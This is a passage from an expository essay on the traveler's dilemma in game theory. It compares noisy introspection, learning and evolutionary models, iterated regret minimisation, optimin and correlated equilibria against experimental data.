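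The game with claims of 2, 3 and 4 shows how this differs from equilibrium. Let *p* = 1.5, and let Lucy's own error parameter be 1 and double with each layer. She then expects Pete to claim 2 about 42 percent of the time, so she claims 2 about 53 percent of the time. If Pete reasons as she does, he will claim 2 as often as she does, which is more than she expects. Goeree and Holt's model allows for such surprises, while logit equilibrium, which gives 59 percent here, rules them out.

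The model has two parameters: the player's own noise and the rate at which it grows from layer to layer. If the noise doesn't grow, beliefs and choices coincide and the result is a logit equilibrium. If it grows so fast that Lucy expects Pete to choose at random, she is a level-1 player who makes mistakes. Goeree and Holt estimated both parameters from 37 other games, each with only a few actions, and compared the model's accuracy with that of Nash equilibrium and logit equilibrium.

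The extra number is useful because the Virginia students' first claims differed from their later ones, especially when *p* was large. A model of introspection can describe the first round, but it doesn't explain how claims changed between then and the last round.

### Why learning may stop short of equilibrium

In the simplest account of learning, players adjust their claims towards whatever would have paid more, with some random error. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt show how such a process can lead to a logit equilibrium. They prove that this equilibrium is stable in potential games, where a single function tracks what any player gains by changing their choice alone. The traveler's dilemma with three or more claims is not a potential game, so their proof doesn't guarantee that claims will settle.

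Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, argues that this instability is what keeps players from reaching the Nash equilibrium. People learn what each claim is worth by making it repeatedly, but their experience is only reliable if the other players' behaviour holds still. His model works as follows:

1. Players start at a precision of zero, with every claim equally likely.
2. They respond to one another by the logit formula, then respond to those responses, and so on.
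3. If the frequencies settle, players can estimate payoffs better, so the precision rises slightly and step 2 begins again.
4. If the frequencies stop settling, precision can rise no further, and the last stable frequencies are the prediction.

Compte illustrates the instability with a related game in which two players share a growing sum. Each chooses when to stop its growth, and whoever stops first gets the larger share. At a fairly high precision, the best stopping time falls from 60 to 3 and then jumps back to 60. When most players stop early, a player loses little by stopping late, so players spread out over the late times. Once enough do, stopping late becomes profitable again.

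In the traveler's dilemma with claims from 80 to 200, the precision at which learning stops falls from 0.31 at *p* = 10 to 0.12 at *p* = 25 and 0.04 at *p* = 80. The corresponding error parameters are about 3, 8 and 25, whereas Capra and colleagues estimated a single value of 8.3 for all treatments from their data. Compte finds that his model broadly matches the Virginia averages when *p* is small. When *p* is above 40, the most common claim in the model is 80, as it should be, but so many players claim more that the average is too high.

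He deals with this by supposing that players aim at a claim and sometimes hit a nearby one, each further step from the target being 0.6 times as likely. Without these slips, claims at *p* = 80 fail to settle only when the precision is between 0.04 and 0.07. The slips get players past this narrow range, after which they all aim at 80. At *p* = 20 the range is 0.15 to 0.42, and the slips raise its lower end only to 0.16. The slips therefore fix the model at *p* = 80, where it needs fixing, and change little at *p* = 20. But they add an adjustable parameter to Compte's approach, whose main attraction was having none.

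### Evolution in a population

Evolutionary models remove the reasoning altogether. Each member of a population has a fixed claim and plays against the others, and claims that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation.

In the standard model, the replicator dynamics, the population is infinite and a claim's share grows at a rate equal to its earnings minus the population's average. Ramírez and colleagues find that, at any *p*, the highest claims die out, then the next highest, until only the floor is left, which is also the Nash equilibrium. Iyer, Reyes and Killingback (2014), in *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas*, also find that the replicator dynamics doesn't explain what people do. Their results match the experiments when they replace the game with a smoothed version in which claims vary continuously.

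Manapat, Rand, Pawlowitsch and Nowak (2012), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics resolve the Traveler's Dilemma*, keep the game unchanged but model a finite population, in which luck (random drift) can make a claim more common even if it earns less. The model's two parameters are the mutation rate and the intensity of selection, which is how strongly earnings affect reproduction. Weak selection favours high claims if *p* is small compared with the ceiling and low claims if *p* is large. With suitable values of the two parameters, the model also reproduces experimental data.

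Drift helps high claims because their disadvantage is greatest when they are rare. If everyone claims 2 and a single mutant claims 100, with *p* = 2, the mutant earns nothing while the others earn about $2 a game. The mutant's descendants die out in an infinite population, but in a small one they may become numerous by chance and then earn $100 when they meet one another.

When mutations are rare and selection is weak, a standard result for large populations is that the claim with the advantage in any pair is the one that would earn more if half the population made each. The higher claim, *h*, then earns *h* half the time and *l* − *p* the other half, where *l* is the lower claim. The lower claim earns *l* + *p* half the time and *l* the other half. The higher claim therefore has the advantage if the two are more than 2*p* apart. At *p* = 2, a claim of 100 has the advantage over every claim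 below 96 and is at a disadvantage only against 97, 98 and 99. Over all pairs of claims from 2 to 100 taken together, selection favours claims above 51 if *p* is less than 24.75 and claims below 51 if *p* is greater.

Ramírez and colleagues argue that high claims need a diverse population, including strategies that currently do badly. If a population can change its claims only in small steps, each claim competes only with neighbouring ones, and the lower claim always wins. To escape this, some members have to make claims far from everyone else's and meet others who have done the same.

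They first add mutation to the replicator dynamics. With probability *q*, an offspring makes a random claim other than its parent's. At *q* = 0.7 and *p* = 2, no claim dies out and the most common one is 96. Larger values of *p* lower the most common claim. The result is less impressive than it looks because mutation at this rate supplies the level-0 players. Seven in ten offspring pick another claim at random, which spreads the population over the whole range. The level-1 claim of 96 is one of the two best responses to an opponent who picks evenly from that range.

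Their other population model is less extreme in this respect. It follows 100 players for 1,000 generations at *p* = 2. Each new generation is sampled at random from the last, and a player's weight in the sampling grows exponentially with total earnings multiplied by a selection coefficient of 1, 0.1 or 0.01. Each new player may also mutate, which moves the claim up or down by a limited amount. Frequent and large mutations lead to high claims. Strong selection tends to lead to low claims, because it magnifies the small advantage of undercutting and so removes the variety that high claims depend on. When selection is weakest, chance matters more than earnings.

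Ramírez and colleagues also describe a process for just two players that they call introspection dynamics. From time to time, a player picks an alternative claim at random and considers what it would have earned against the opponent's current claim. The player then switches with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*β* × gain)), which is the logit formula for a choice between two options, with *β* as the precision.

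Suppose both players claim 2, *p* = 2 and *β* = 1, and Lucy considers claiming 60. Switching would lose her $2, so she does it with a probability of about 12 percent. If she switches, Pete earns $4 by claiming 2, and each of his 98 alternatives would earn him more, most of them much more. One unprofitable move by Lucy is therefore enough to raise both players' claims. Claims fall more slowly, because only a few claims just below the opponent's would earn a player more, and a random pick usually misses them. High claims emerge over a wide range of values of *β*, without mutation or a population.

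### Can noise explain anything?

In 2008, Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok objected that quantal response equilibrium, a theory of noisy choice, could fit any data given enough freedom to choose the noise. They proved that, in its general form, "it can rationalize any distribution of behavior in any normal form game," as Goeree and colleagues quote them.

The proof relies on letting the errors differ from one action to another. Suppose one option pays $1 and another pays $2. A player sees the second payoff correctly but sees the first with an error that averages zero, usually adding $2 and rarely subtracting a very large amount. This player will usually take the worse option. Goeree and colleagues reply that researchers who apply the theory assume that the errors for all actions are independent and follow the same distribution. A better action is then always more likely to be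 chosen than a worse one. They admit that this is a weak restriction in a single prisoner's dilemma, where it only rules out cooperation rates of one half or more. The restriction is stronger when one precision has to fit several treatments, as it did with the six values of *p* at Virginia.

The reply is sound, but the precision can still be set differently for each experiment. Goeree and colleagues see no reason why a value that works for one group of people should work for another. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) uses different precisions for different games when it plots the theory's predictions, because the predictions are more sensitive in some games than in others. A researcher who has data from only one treatment can therefore adjust the predicted average claim a good deal. Compte's model answers this objection by calculating a separate precision for each game instead of estimating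 it, at least when *p* is small enough that he doesn't need the slips.

*Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) raises the separate problem that predictions can depend on how the actions are listed. If two actions have equal payoffs, the logit formula gives each a probability of one half, but if one of them is listed under two names, its total probability rises to two thirds. Although the game is unchanged, other players should now respond to the new frequencies, and in some games this reverses the prediction.

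With claims from 180 to 300 and *p* = 5, 299 weakly dominates 300. In any logit equilibrium, whatever the precision, 300 must therefore be less common than 299, so fewer than half of the players can claim it. But most people claimed 300 in both Goeree and Holt's experiment and Rubinstein's survey. Noisy introspection can't explain this either, since its players also respond to payoffs by the logit formula. Level-k reasoning can only count these people as level 0. Noise and limited reasoning explain why it pays to claim nearly as much as the rules allow when *p* is small. But people who claim exactly 300 must have some other reason, such as reluctance to undercut a partner or the appeal of a round number.

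## Regret minimisation

In the theories of noisy choice and limited reasoning, Lucy has some idea, right or wrong, of how likely Pete is to make each claim. Regret minimisation suits a player who has no such idea. Jürg Niehans proposed it in 1948, and Leonard Savage in 1951, for decisions by one person. Halpern and Pass applied it to games in a paper first drafted in 2007 and published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2012. In their version, both travelers claim 97 when *p* = 2.

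### Largest regret

The **regret** of Lucy's claim is the most she could have received, given what Pete claimed, minus what she did receive. Suppose *p* = 2 and she claims 60. If Pete claims 100, she gets $62 but could have had $101 by claiming 99, so her regret is $39. If he claims 40, she gets $38 but could have had $41 by claiming 39, so her regret is $3. The **largest regret** of a claim is the highest regret it can have across all of Pete's possible claims. For a claim of 60, it is $39, which occurs when Pete claims 100.

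Halpern and Pass have each player keep only the claims whose largest regret is smallest. The players then recalculate the regrets as if the game had only the remaining claims, and repeat the elimination until no more claims drop out.

With claims from 2 to 100 and *p* above 1, Lucy's regret depends on Pete's claim as follows:

| Pete's claim | Lucy's regret |
|---|---|
| higher than hers by *d* | *d* − 1 |
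| equal to hers, above 2 | *p* − 1 |
| lower than hers, above 2 | 2*p* − 1 |
| 2, when hers is higher | *p* |
| 2, when hers is also 2 | 0 |

The third row is the important one. If Pete undercuts her, she receives his claim minus *p*. If she had undercut him by one, she would have received his claim minus 1 plus *p*, which is 2*p* − 1 more. This difference is the same however far he undercut her.

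Lucy can therefore go wrong in two ways. If she claims too little, it costs her the most when Pete claims 100, and she then loses 99 minus her claim. If she claims too much, Pete may undercut her, which can cost her 2*p* − 1. For any claim of 4 or more, her largest regret is the larger of these two numbers. Claims of 2 and 3 are exceptions because Pete cannot undercut them in the same way.

### From 99 claims to one

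At *p* = 2, being undercut costs 3, so the largest regret of any claim from 4 up is at least 3. It is exactly 3 for claims from 96 to 100 and more for everything below. The first round therefore leaves 96, 97, 98, 99 and 100, and it removes the game's only equilibrium claim. Apt goes through this case in a chapter called *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*. These are Lucy's regrets in the second round, when both travelers consider only the five remaining claims:

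| Lucy's claim ↓ / Pete's claim → | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | **2** |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Claiming 97 minimises Lucy's maximum regret because 96 is the only remaining claim that undercuts it. If Pete claims 96, her best reply is to match him, since 95 is no longer available, so she regrets only the $2 penalty. Higher claims still carry a possible regret of 3, as does 96, which earns $3 less than the best reply if Pete claims 100.

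The same reasoning works for any whole-number *p* from 2 to 48. The first round leaves the claims from 100 − 2*p* to 100, which all have a largest regret of 2*p* − 1. In the second round, the lowest of these claims still has that largest regret because Pete may claim 100. The claim just above it has a largest regret of 2*p* − 2, and the others stay at 2*p* − 1, so only 101 − 2*p* is left. The procedure takes two rounds, whereas removing weakly dominated claims takes 98.

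| *p* | Left after the first round | Final claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 to 100 | 97 |
| 5 | 90 to 100 | 91 |
| 10 | 80 to 100 | 81 |
| 25 | 50 to 100 | 51 |
| 48 | 4 to 100 | 5 |
| 49 to 96 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 98 or more | 2 | 2 |

The last rows differ from what Halpern and Pass report. In the version of their paper dated February 2013, they state that 2 is the unique choice once *p* reaches 50. At *p* = 50, however, a claim of 3 does slightly better:

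| Lucy's claim | Worst case | She gets | She could have got | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pete claims 100 | 52 | 149 | 97 |
| 3 | Pete claims 100 | 53 | 149 | 96 |
| 4 | Pete claims 3 | −47 | 52 | 99 |

Every claim above 4 also has a largest regret of 99. A claim of 3 has a smaller one because only 2 can undercut it, and against 2 she would regret only the penalty of 50. That regret rises with *p*, but it doesn't exceed the 96 she would regret against a claim of 100 until *p* passes 96. At *p* = 97, claims of 2 and 3 both have a largest regret of 97, and the second round removes 3.

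The error changes the answer by only a dollar, but it matters for the comparison with Nash equilibrium. Regret minimisation agrees with Nash equilibrium only once *p* is nearly as large as the distance from floor to ceiling. At *p* = 50, both travelers minimise regret by claiming 3, but either could then gain $49 by claiming 2.

### Comparison with experiments

In comparing their rule with the 1999 experiment at the University of Virginia, Halpern and Pass note only that claims fall as *p* rises in both. A more exact comparison is possible. When claims can range from 80 to 200, the rule gives a claim of 201 − 2*p* for *p* up to 59, and 81 for larger *p* up to 118.

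| *p* (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim after iterated regret minimisation | 191 | 181 | 161 | 151 | 101 | 81 |
| Students' average in the last three rounds | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |
| Difference | +4 | +5 | −42 | −13 | −16 | 0 |

The regret rule's predictions are off by about 13 cents on average. The logit equilibrium is about as accurate, but the experimenters estimated its error parameter from the same data, whereas regret minimisation has no parameters to fit. Both theories have their largest error at *p* = 20, and the regret rule also predicts claims that are too high at 25 and 50.

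Halpern and Pass recommend the rule for intelligent but inexperienced people who are playing a game for the first time. However, in the first round at *p* = 50 and *p* = 80, the students claimed about 30 and 40 cents more than the rule predicts. They came close to the predictions only after they had seen what others claimed, when they had less reason to ignore probabilities.

These data also can't show that anyone was minimising regret, because for every *p* in the table except 80, the rule's answer is one of the two best claims for a level-1 player, who expects the opponent to pick at random.

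Results from other ranges of claims are mixed. In the Strasbourg classroom experiment, with claims from 2 to 100, the rule gives 91 at *p* = 5 and 31 at *p* = 35, and the students averaged 78 and 41. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, with claims from 180 to 300, the rule gives 291 at *p* = 5 and 180 at *p* = 180. Most players claimed 300 at *p* = 5, but most did claim 180 at *p* = 180.

The first round of the procedure allows those claims of 300, which noisy choice and noisy introspection can't explain. At *p* = 5, every claim from 290 to 300 has the same largest regret of 9. Because the rule looks only at the worst case, it treats 299 and 300 as equally good, although 299 never earns less than 300 and sometimes earns more. The rule therefore allows more of the claims people make, but it is hard to defend as advice.

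The game theorists' entries at *p* = 2 seem to give the best support. But Apt goes too far in writing that empirical studies have confirmed the outcome in which both players claim 97. A claim of 97 did earn the most, but nearly half of the experts' single claims were either 100 or below 95. The experiment therefore supports 97 as advice for someone facing those opponents, but not as a prediction of what they would claim.

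Halpern and Pass also apply the rule to other games where people depart from equilibrium. One is a version of matching pennies in which each player chooses *a* or *b*. The first player gets 80 if the choices match and 40 if they differ, and the second player gets the reverse. If the first player's payoff when both choose *a* rises to 320, the first player still chooses *a* only half of the time in equilibrium, because any other frequency would give the second player a clear best choice. In Goeree and Holt's experiments with this higher payoff, 96 percent of first players chose *a* and 86 percent of second players chose *b*.

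Regret minimisation gives exactly these two choices. The first player risks a regret of 280 by choosing *b* and only 40 by choosing *a*. The second player's options tie in the first round, but *b* is better for the second player once only *a* remains for the first. This result is more impressive than those for the traveler's dilemma because the rule explains why one player departs from equilibrium and the other does not.

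### The beliefs behind the procedure

Common knowledge that players maximise their earnings leads to 2, so Halpern and Pass need a different account of what the travelers believe. They suppose that Lucy ranks her beliefs:

1. Her main belief makes no assumption about Pete, who may write any number.
2. She gives an infinitely small probability to the possibility that he minimises regret while making no assumption about her.
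3. She gives a probability infinitely smaller again to the possibility that he has thought about her in the way described in step 2, and so on.

A less likely belief matters only if the more likely ones leave a tie. At *p* = 2, Lucy's main belief leaves the claims from 96 to 100 tied. Her second belief is that Pete minimises regret, so he will also write one of those numbers, and this breaks the tie in favour of 97. Her third belief therefore has no effect. Halpern and Pass prove that in any finite game, the strategies that fit such a series of beliefs are exactly those that survive their procedure.

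This reverses Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler's repair of repeated weak dominance, in which players treat irrational choices as infinitely unlikely. Here, players treat rational opponents, meaning those who minimise regret, as infinitely unlikely. Halpern and Pass see a resemblance to the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, in which fewer people reach each further level of reasoning, though the decline in that model is much less steep.

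Halpern and Pass use these beliefs to answer the objection that 97 is not a best response to itself, since Lucy should claim 96 if Pete is going to claim 97. They accept this but reply that Lucy doesn't know what Pete will claim. She thinks it overwhelmingly likely that he might do anything, and 97 protects her reasonably well whatever he claims.

The reply works as long as the theory isn't widely known. If travelers learned that everyone claims 97, Lucy would mainly expect a claim of 97, and she would then minimise regret by claiming 96. Halpern and Pass point out that a player who is certain of the opponent's strategy minimises regret by making a best response to it. So if two travelers were each certain that the other would claim 2, both would claim 2. Although the rule can guide people who know nothing about each other, it can't describe a settled custom among people who know what to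 expect.

Making no assumption about Pete also means ignoring any inconclusive evidence about him. Suppose that 99 out of 100 earlier travelers claimed 50. Lucy should surely claim 49, which would usually earn her $51. But if she counts every other number as possible, her largest regrets don't change, and the rule still gives 97, which would usually earn her $48.

### Whose options count in the second round?

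A less obvious difficulty is that the second round can understate Lucy's regret. In the table of five claims, if she claims 97 and Pete claims 96, she regrets only $2, the difference between her $94 and the $96 she would get by matching him. But she could have written 95 and earned $97. She dropped that claim because Pete might write 100, which is no reason to leave it out when she works out what she missed against 96.

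Bobbio (2017), in *A plausibility model for Iterated Eliminating Regret-Dominated Strategies algorithm*, shows that the result depends on which options regret is measured against. He examines a logical model by Cui, Luo and Sim, in which players repeatedly announce that they are rational and rule out whatever conflicts with the announcements. Cui, Luo and Sim define regret against all the original options, but they reached 97 by recalculating the regrets using only the five surviving claims. Bobbio finds that under their own definition they would have stopped at 96 to 100, because all five claims then have a largest regret of 3.

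The same is true for every *p* from 2 to 48. Without the recalculation, the procedure stops after one round and leaves every claim of 100 − 2*p* or more. For the Virginia experiment, this predicts claims of 190 to 200 at *p* = 5 and 180 to 200 at *p* = 10, and the students' final average falls within the predicted range in each case. At *p* = 50, the prediction is 100 to 200, which is vague and still above the students' average of 85.

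Halpern and Pass define regret relative to the surviving strategies, so their derivation of 97 is consistent. But the exact number depends on this convention, which their account of Lucy's beliefs does little to justify. The argument for a claim in the high nineties is much stronger, because it needs only the first round of regret minimisation.

### Mixed strategies

Lucy can reduce her largest regret a little by choosing at random. In Halpern and Pass's example for *p* = 2, she claims 100 with probability one half, 99 with probability one quarter, and so on down, halving each time. Her average regret is then below 3 whatever Pete claims, because there is always some chance that her claim is a good reply to his. The improvement is tiny when his claim is low, because she almost never claims so little.

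They don't calculate the best mixture, but they show that its largest regret is more than 2.9. If Pete claims 100, Lucy's regret is 97 for claiming 2 and 96 for claiming 3. To keep her average regret below 3, she can therefore claim 2 or 3 at most 3/96 of the time. If Pete claims 3, she then makes a higher claim at least 93/96 of the time, with a regret of 3, so her average is still above 2.9.

The same limit means she must claim more than 90 at least two thirds of the time. Halpern and Pass observe that the experts' entries looked much like such a mixture. This is weak evidence that the experts were minimising regret, because by this rule the best mixture is barely better than a single claim of 100, whose largest regret is 3, less than 0.1 above the lowest possible. Most of the experts also submitted a single claim, so if they were minimising regret in this way, they were not using the mixtures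 that do it best.

Halpern and Pass believe, but haven't proved, that only one mixture minimises regret in the traveler's dilemma. If so, the procedure ends after one round and no longer singles out 97.

Allowing mixtures hurts the rule's predictions more in the matching pennies game. The first player should then choose *a* seven eighths of the time, which is fairly close to the observed 96 percent. But the second player should toss a coin, whereas 86 percent of the people in that role chose *b*. The rule's success in this game therefore depends on leaving mixtures out. Halpern and Pass suggest that people are unlikely to use a mixture that is hard to calculate. This is a fair point about the traveler's dilemma, but it doesn't apply to a mixture as simple as a coin toss.

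### The order of removal

Halpern and Pass remove every claim that fails the test at once. They acknowledge that removing only some of them can lead to a different result, as it can with weakly dominated strategies. Apt gives a small example, in which the first player chooses a row and the second a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| Bottom | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Top minimises the first player's largest regret, and Right minimises the second player's. If both players drop their other option at the same time, the result is Top and Right, with payoffs of 0 and 3. If the second player drops Left first, the first player only has to consider Right, against which Bottom is better. The result is then Bottom and Right, with a payoff of 1 each.

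The order in which claims are removed can also change the answer in the traveler's dilemma. At *p* = 2, five claims survive the first round. If only 99 is then removed, the most Lucy can get against 100 is $100, so the largest regret of claiming 96 falls from 3 to 2, tying with 97. Removing 98 and 100 next leaves only 96 and 97, and the procedure ends at 96 because it is never worse than 97.

The ranked beliefs provide some defence, because they correspond only to removing everything at once, so a player who accepts them has no order to choose. A difference of one dollar is also harmless in the traveler's dilemma. In Apt's game, though, the order determines whether the first player ends up making a best response, and Halpern and Pass leave open the question of robustness in general.

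### Coordination games

Minimising regret often helps players coordinate. If two players get $100 each by both choosing one action, $1 each by both choosing another, and nothing if they differ, both ways of matching are equilibria. The most a player can regret is $1 after choosing the first action and $100 after choosing the second, so both players choose the first. The rule doesn't help if the two equilibria pay the same.

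But regret minimisation can also select the worst equilibrium, as Halpern and Pass show with a game of their own. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 20. If both name *k*, each gets 2 to the power of *k* dollars, which is $2 for 1 and $1,048,576 for 20. If the numbers differ by exactly one, the player with the higher number loses an amount that grows with the number, and the other gets nothing. Any other pair of different numbers pays nothing. Every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium.

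A player who names 20 when the other names 19 loses $524,290 and could have won $524,288, a regret of $1,048,578. For every other number, the largest regret is $1,048,576, from missing the top prize. The players therefore reject 20 because of a $2 difference. They reject 19 in the same way in the next round, and after 19 rounds only 1 is left. The rule takes them from about a million dollars each to two dollars each, in steps very like those in the traveler's dilemma.

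Halpern and Pass reply that people might well avoid 20 for fear of the loss. They support this with a two-action game in which the better equilibrium pays 10 each and the worse one pays 1 each. A player who tries for the better one alone gets −10, and the other player gets 0. Regret minimisation selects the worse equilibrium, but so does risk dominance, a standard criterion that picks the action that does better on average against an opponent equally likely to choose either. The two criteria always agree in symmetric games with two actions.

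This is a good answer for two actions, and it gives players a reason to avoid 20 in the longer game, but it doesn't explain why they should go all the way down to 1. In terms of the ranked beliefs, Lucy's main belief leaves the numbers from 1 to 19 tied. Whether she tries for half a million dollars or for two dollars then depends on eighteen further beliefs, each infinitely less likely than the one before.

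### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting (betraying the other player) is always best, so it never causes regret. When two people play the game many times, cooperation becomes more attractive, and people often cooperate. Halpern and Pass find that iterated regret minimisation still leads both players to defect in every round.

This is because a player who makes no assumptions must allow for very strange opponents. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as before, and the game lasts ten rounds. An opponent might defect in the first round, then cooperate for ever if Lucy defected in that round but defect for ever if she cooperated. If she opens by cooperating, she gets at most 9 points against this opponent when she could have had 28, so her regret is at least 19. The largest regret of always defecting is only 17.

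Halpern and Pass call a strategy that rewards defection in this way extremely unreasonable, and they propose that players need not consider it. They suppose instead that each player assumes the other will play tit for tat (cooperating at first, then copying the opponent's last move) for some number of rounds and then defect. Under this assumption, they find that a player in a long game minimises regret by playing tit for tat until the last round. With these payoffs, never switching to defection does equally well, as does switching one or two rounds earlier. All four strategies cooperate for at least the first seven rounds out of ten.

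This saves cooperation, but the result now depends mostly on the restriction on beliefs. Halpern and Pass admit they need a better account of where such a restriction comes from. Without one, a theorist can allow every strategy in one game and only a select few in another until the answers look right.

The traveler's dilemma is sensitive to the same choice. Its answer of 101 − 2*p* is the highest allowed claim plus 1 minus 2*p*, so it depends on the possibility that Pete will claim 100. If both travelers rule out 100 because 99 weakly dominates it, the highest claim is 99 and the answer at *p* = 2 falls from 97 to 96. If they then rule out 99 as well, it falls to 95. Each claim they exclude at the top lowers the answer by a dollar, so even regret minimisers will approach 2 if they first assume enough about each other's rationality.

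### Regret as a feeling

Halpern and Pass use regret as a rule for choosing under ignorance. Later work shows that this rule is separate from the idea that people make high claims because they dread finding out what they missed, and that the two have different consequences.

*Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) models players who care about money and also suffer when they learn that they could have done better. Lucy's satisfaction is her payment minus *θ* times her regret, where *θ* measures how sensitive she is to regret. She maximises her average satisfaction, weighting each of Pete's possible claims by how likely she thinks it is.

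If both claims are announced afterwards, her regret is the best payment available against Pete's claim minus the payment she received. Her satisfaction is therefore

(1 + *θ*) × her payment − *θ* × the best payment available.

The last term depends only on what Pete wrote, so she can't affect it. She should choose whichever claim earns the most on average, just as she would without regret. Battigalli and colleagues prove this for all games in which players move at the same time and learn everything afterwards, as long as regret is proportional to the money missed. In the traveler's dilemma, (2, 2) therefore remains the only equilibrium, however painful regret is. Halpern and Pass derive high claims by considering the worst case and ignoring probabilities.

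The result changes if the airline tells the travelers only what it will pay them. At *p* = 2, a traveler who claims 100 and receives $48 can work out that the other claimed 50. A traveler who claims 2 and receives $4 learns only that the other claimed more. Battigalli and colleagues prove that if two choices earn the same on average, players with proportional regret will never prefer the one that reveals more. Lower claims always reveal less in this game, so if fear of regret had any effect, it would push claims down.

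Vravosinos (2025), in *Regret, blame, and division of responsibility in games*, argues that regret can raise claims because Lucy regrets her choice less if she can blame Pete for the result. Suppose she claims $100 and he claims $50. Her ordinary regret is $3, because she could have claimed $49. But Pete would also have earned more by claiming $99, and Lucy would then have received $97 instead of $48. If she gives even a small weight to this difference, it cancels her regret. Pete cannot blame Lucy for his own mistake, because she could not have helped both of them by choosing differently, so blame reduces regret only for high claims.

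Vravosinos tested this with 254 participants at New York University, who claimed from 80 to 200 with eight values of *p* from 5 to 60. They also imagined themselves in bad outcomes of unrelated games and rated how much they would regret their own choice and blame the other player. Those more inclined to blame than the median claimed about 15 more on average, and the difference was significant at every value of *p*.

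People who blame others for missing a mutually better result might care more about mutual benefit. As a test of this, 74 of the participants also divided money with another person, contributed to a shared fund and played a prisoner's dilemma. The blamers were not clearly more generous or cooperative in any of these. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but altruism would have to have a strong effect to explain a gap of 15 in the traveler's dilemma, and these tests showed no sign of one.

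## Caution, commitment and other solution concepts

A player who minimises regret guards against missing a large payment, but a more cautious player might want to avoid a small one. The **maximin** rule chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest. A claim of 2 guarantees Lucy at least $2. If the other traveler claims 2, any higher claim leaves her with nothing at *p* = 2 and $78 in debt at *p* = 80. Maximin therefore selects a claim of 2 at every positive *p*. Mixing doesn't help, because any chance of a higher claim lowers her expected payoff against a claim of 2.

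This is reasonable advice at *p* = 80 for someone who can't afford the debt, but at *p* = 2 following it means giving up a good chance of nearly $100 to guarantee $2.

The rule comes from John von Neumann's work on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent who wants money also wants to hurt you. But if both travelers meant to claim 100, Pete would have to cut his own payment from $100 to $4 to reduce Lucy's to nothing.

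### Optimin

Mehmet Ismail's optimin criterion still treats players as cautious but no longer assumes that their opponents are spiteful. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) assumes that players follow the rule "Do not harm yourself for the sake of harming others."

Suppose the travelers tacitly agree on a pair of claims. Lucy's value for the agreement is the least she can get by keeping to it if Pete either keeps to it or switches to a claim that pays him more. A pair of claims satisfies the criterion if no other pair gives one traveler a higher value without giving the other a lower one.

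If Lucy and Pete agree to claim 100 each, Pete profits by switching to a claim *j* only if *j* + *p* is more than 100. When *p* = 2, only 99 meets this condition, so Lucy's value is $97. In general, Pete's lowest profitable claim is 101 − *p*, which leaves Lucy with 101 − 2*p*. Iterated regret minimisation gives the same number, but as the amount to claim. Agreements on a lower matching claim have lower values, except at the minimum claim, where the value is $2 because nobody can profit by switching.

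The tie at the ceiling is therefore better when 101 − 2*p* is greater than 2, that is, when *p* is below 49.5. It guarantees $3 at *p* = 49 but only $1 at *p* = 50. For other ranges, the switch comes when *p* passes (ceiling − floor + 1)/2.

Ismail (2023) states in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* that only (100, 100) satisfies the criterion when *p* is small and only (2, 2) when *p* is large. If travelers make single claims, this is right at *p* = 2 and again from *p* = 97. In between, the pair of 99 and 100 also satisfies the criterion. At *p* = 5, for example, the traveler who claims 100 is guaranteed $94, because the other is already making a best response, while the tie at 100 guarantees only $91. The traveler who claims 99 is guaranteed only $85, but no other pair guarantees both travelers at least as much. The switching point at 49.5 therefore applies only to the choice among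 ties.

Ismail also proves that for every Nash equilibrium, some optimin guarantees each player at least their equilibrium payoff, even if the others deviate profitably. He proposes this as a benchmark for AI systems in games that aren't zero-sum.

But optimin's guarantee depends on Pete trusting Lucy to keep her word and write 100. If he does, the worst he will do is take advantage of her by writing 99, and she gets the promised $97. If he expects her to break her word and write 99, he will write 98, and she gets $96 if she still writes 100. If he has reasoned all the way down to 2, she gets nothing.

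Optimin's prediction also changes too abruptly to fit the experiments. With claims from 80 to 200, the best tie stays at 200 through *p* = 60 and drops to 80 at *p* = 61. At *p* = 50, where the prediction is still 200, the Virginia students' final average was 85. Optimin matches what most of Goeree and Holt's players claimed at both *p* = 5 and *p* = 180, but those values are too far apart to test where the switch happens.

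### Help from a mediator

In a **correlated equilibrium**, a mediator draws a pair of claims at random from a distribution that both travelers know and privately tells each one what to write, and neither can gain by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. A mediator can help in some games, but *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* notes that the traveler's dilemma has only one correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator always recommends 2 to both travelers.

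The proof for mixed strategies also works when a mediator recommends claims, for every *p* above 1. A traveler who is told to claim the highest number the mediator ever recommends knows that the other traveler will not claim more, and can do better with a lower claim unless that number is 2.

In a **coarse correlated equilibrium**, the travelers must decide whether to obey the mediator before they hear its recommendations. A traveler who refuses has to pick a claim alone, while the other still obeys. Leonardos and Melolidakis give an example for *p* = 2 in which the mediator tosses a coin and recommends 100 to both travelers or 98 to both. Obeying earns each of them $99 on average. Lucy would gain nothing by refusing. Writing 97 or 98 would also earn her $99 on average, and writing 99 would earn her $101 or $96, an average of $98.50.

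If the mediator always recommended 100, she would refuse, write 99 and collect $101. The coin removes this opportunity because she doesn't know which number to undercut. But this works only if she can't change her mind afterwards. Once she hears "100", she knows that Pete has heard it too, and she would rather write 99.

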